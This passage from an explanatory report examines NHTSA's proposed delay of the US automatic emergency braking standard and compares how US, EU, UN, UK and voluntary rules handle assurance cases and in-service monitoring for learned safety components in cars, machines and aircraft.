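This is a proposal, not yet law, despite the word "Extends" in its title. The public has 60 days to comment after it appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures to check that a system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Those procedures will not close the gap described above if they test only hardware faults.

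NHTSA bases the delay on preliminary consumer-ratings tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how far short the cars fell.

Earlier results were mixed. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car that cost less than the average new car avoided contact at every test speed and in every scenario with a vehicle ahead, although not on every run of the hardest test. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. The Alliance noted that no vehicle succeeded every time in NHTSA's tests with pedestrians in the dark at 65 km/h.

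In 2024, the agency treated this progress as evidence that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline. It now considers progress slower than expected. Land Line quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles. The 2025 results are limited evidence for that, since no 2025 car had to meet the 2029 standard. But carmakers settle designs years before sale, so waiting until 2029 to see whether they can comply would also be risky.

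The carmakers think the delay is not enough. According to National Law Review, the Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, Alliance president John Bozzella welcomed the proposal but warned that without substantial changes to the standard, cars would brake unpredictably and some models might disappear from the market.

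Safety groups object to any delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years and 90% of new cars have some form of emergency braking. Those systems may not meet the stricter standard, however.

NHTSA earlier estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. If the 360 lives are the yearly saving once nearly every car complies, each year's new cars would save about that many lives over their lifetimes. Two model years without the standard would then lead to roughly 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their brakes anyway.

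False braking could reduce the benefit of emergency braking. In 2024, NHTSA called the petitioners' fears about false braking speculative, but it is now asking for data on false activations and the danger of unexpected braking.

### Where rules require an assurance case

European countries generally require an authority to approve a vehicle type before sale. Since July 2026, EU law has required all new cars to have emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. The technical requirements are in UN Regulation 152, which covers cars and light vans. It requires track tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents on the safety of the electronic system, including how the design avoids false braking. The assessor sees some of the manufacturer's reasoning as well as the test results, but not a full assurance case.

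Regulation 152 also lets drivers switch off automatic emergency braking, which FMVSS 127 mostly forbids. Volkswagen gave NHTSA data from over 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars in Europe. Drivers switched the system off on fewer than 0.005% of trips, which suggests that false braking rarely annoyed them enough to do so. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ in the United States.

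Requirements are stricter for vehicles that drive themselves. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed draft rules for automated driving systems. The rules would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, show that it manages safety properly throughout the company, pass tests, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires similar documents and reports.

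Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It provides for supervision after release, including duties to supply information, but leaves the form of the safety evidence to more detailed rules. In the United States, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles, but Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency has withdrawn it.

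Developers can also follow voluntary standards. UL 4600 requires a safety case, an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, but is meant for products that operate without human supervision. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fits emergency braking better because it covers AI in road vehicles generally, including driver assistance. It calls for an argument that the AI system is safe enough and for measures to keep it safe in operation.

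| Rule or standard | Vehicles | Assurance case | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | New US cars and light trucks | No | No specific duty |
| UN Regulation 152 | Cars and light vans | Partly, through safety documents | No specific duty |
| Draft UN rules on automated driving | Vehicles that drive themselves | Yes | Yes, with reports |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Fully automated vehicles | Yes, in substance | Yes, with reports |
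| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Britain | Depends on detailed rules | Yes |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Autonomous products | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Road vehicles that use AI | Yes, for the AI system | Yes |

A learned emergency brake in a car with a human driver therefore faces the weakest requirements, even though it can brake at full force without the driver's confirmation. General duties still apply, such as a US manufacturer's duty to notify NHTSA within five working days of finding a safety defect. But NHTSA's standing order on crash reports covers automated driving and systems that both steer and control speed, not emergency braking alone. If the brake misses a pedestrian, the regulator may never learn of it unless somebody complains or the manufacturer decides that the brake is defective.

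### Machines and aircraft

From January 20, 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This could include a camera system that stops a mobile machine when a person is near. It is less clear whether it includes a network like SMIRK's, which learns during development but doesn't change in use. A manufacturer who reads the phrase narrowly could avoid the independent assessment, even though such a network can also miss people.

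The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Under the Act as enacted in 2024, these duties start on August 2, 2027 for AI safety components in products that need an independent assessment. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The Act does not impose these duties directly on cars and aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

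Aviation authorities are still working out how to approve learned components. The European agency EASA published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist human crews or work with them, and proposed more formal requirements in November 2025. Its approach, called learning assurance, covers the data, training and verification of the network, much as AMLAS does. It also adds monitoring and data recording in operation.

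The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that separates systems whose learning has ended from those that continue to learn in use. The sign detector that Pai analyses is in the first group, which is simpler. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not provide a method of approval, so a developer still has to agree with the agency on what evidence would be enough.
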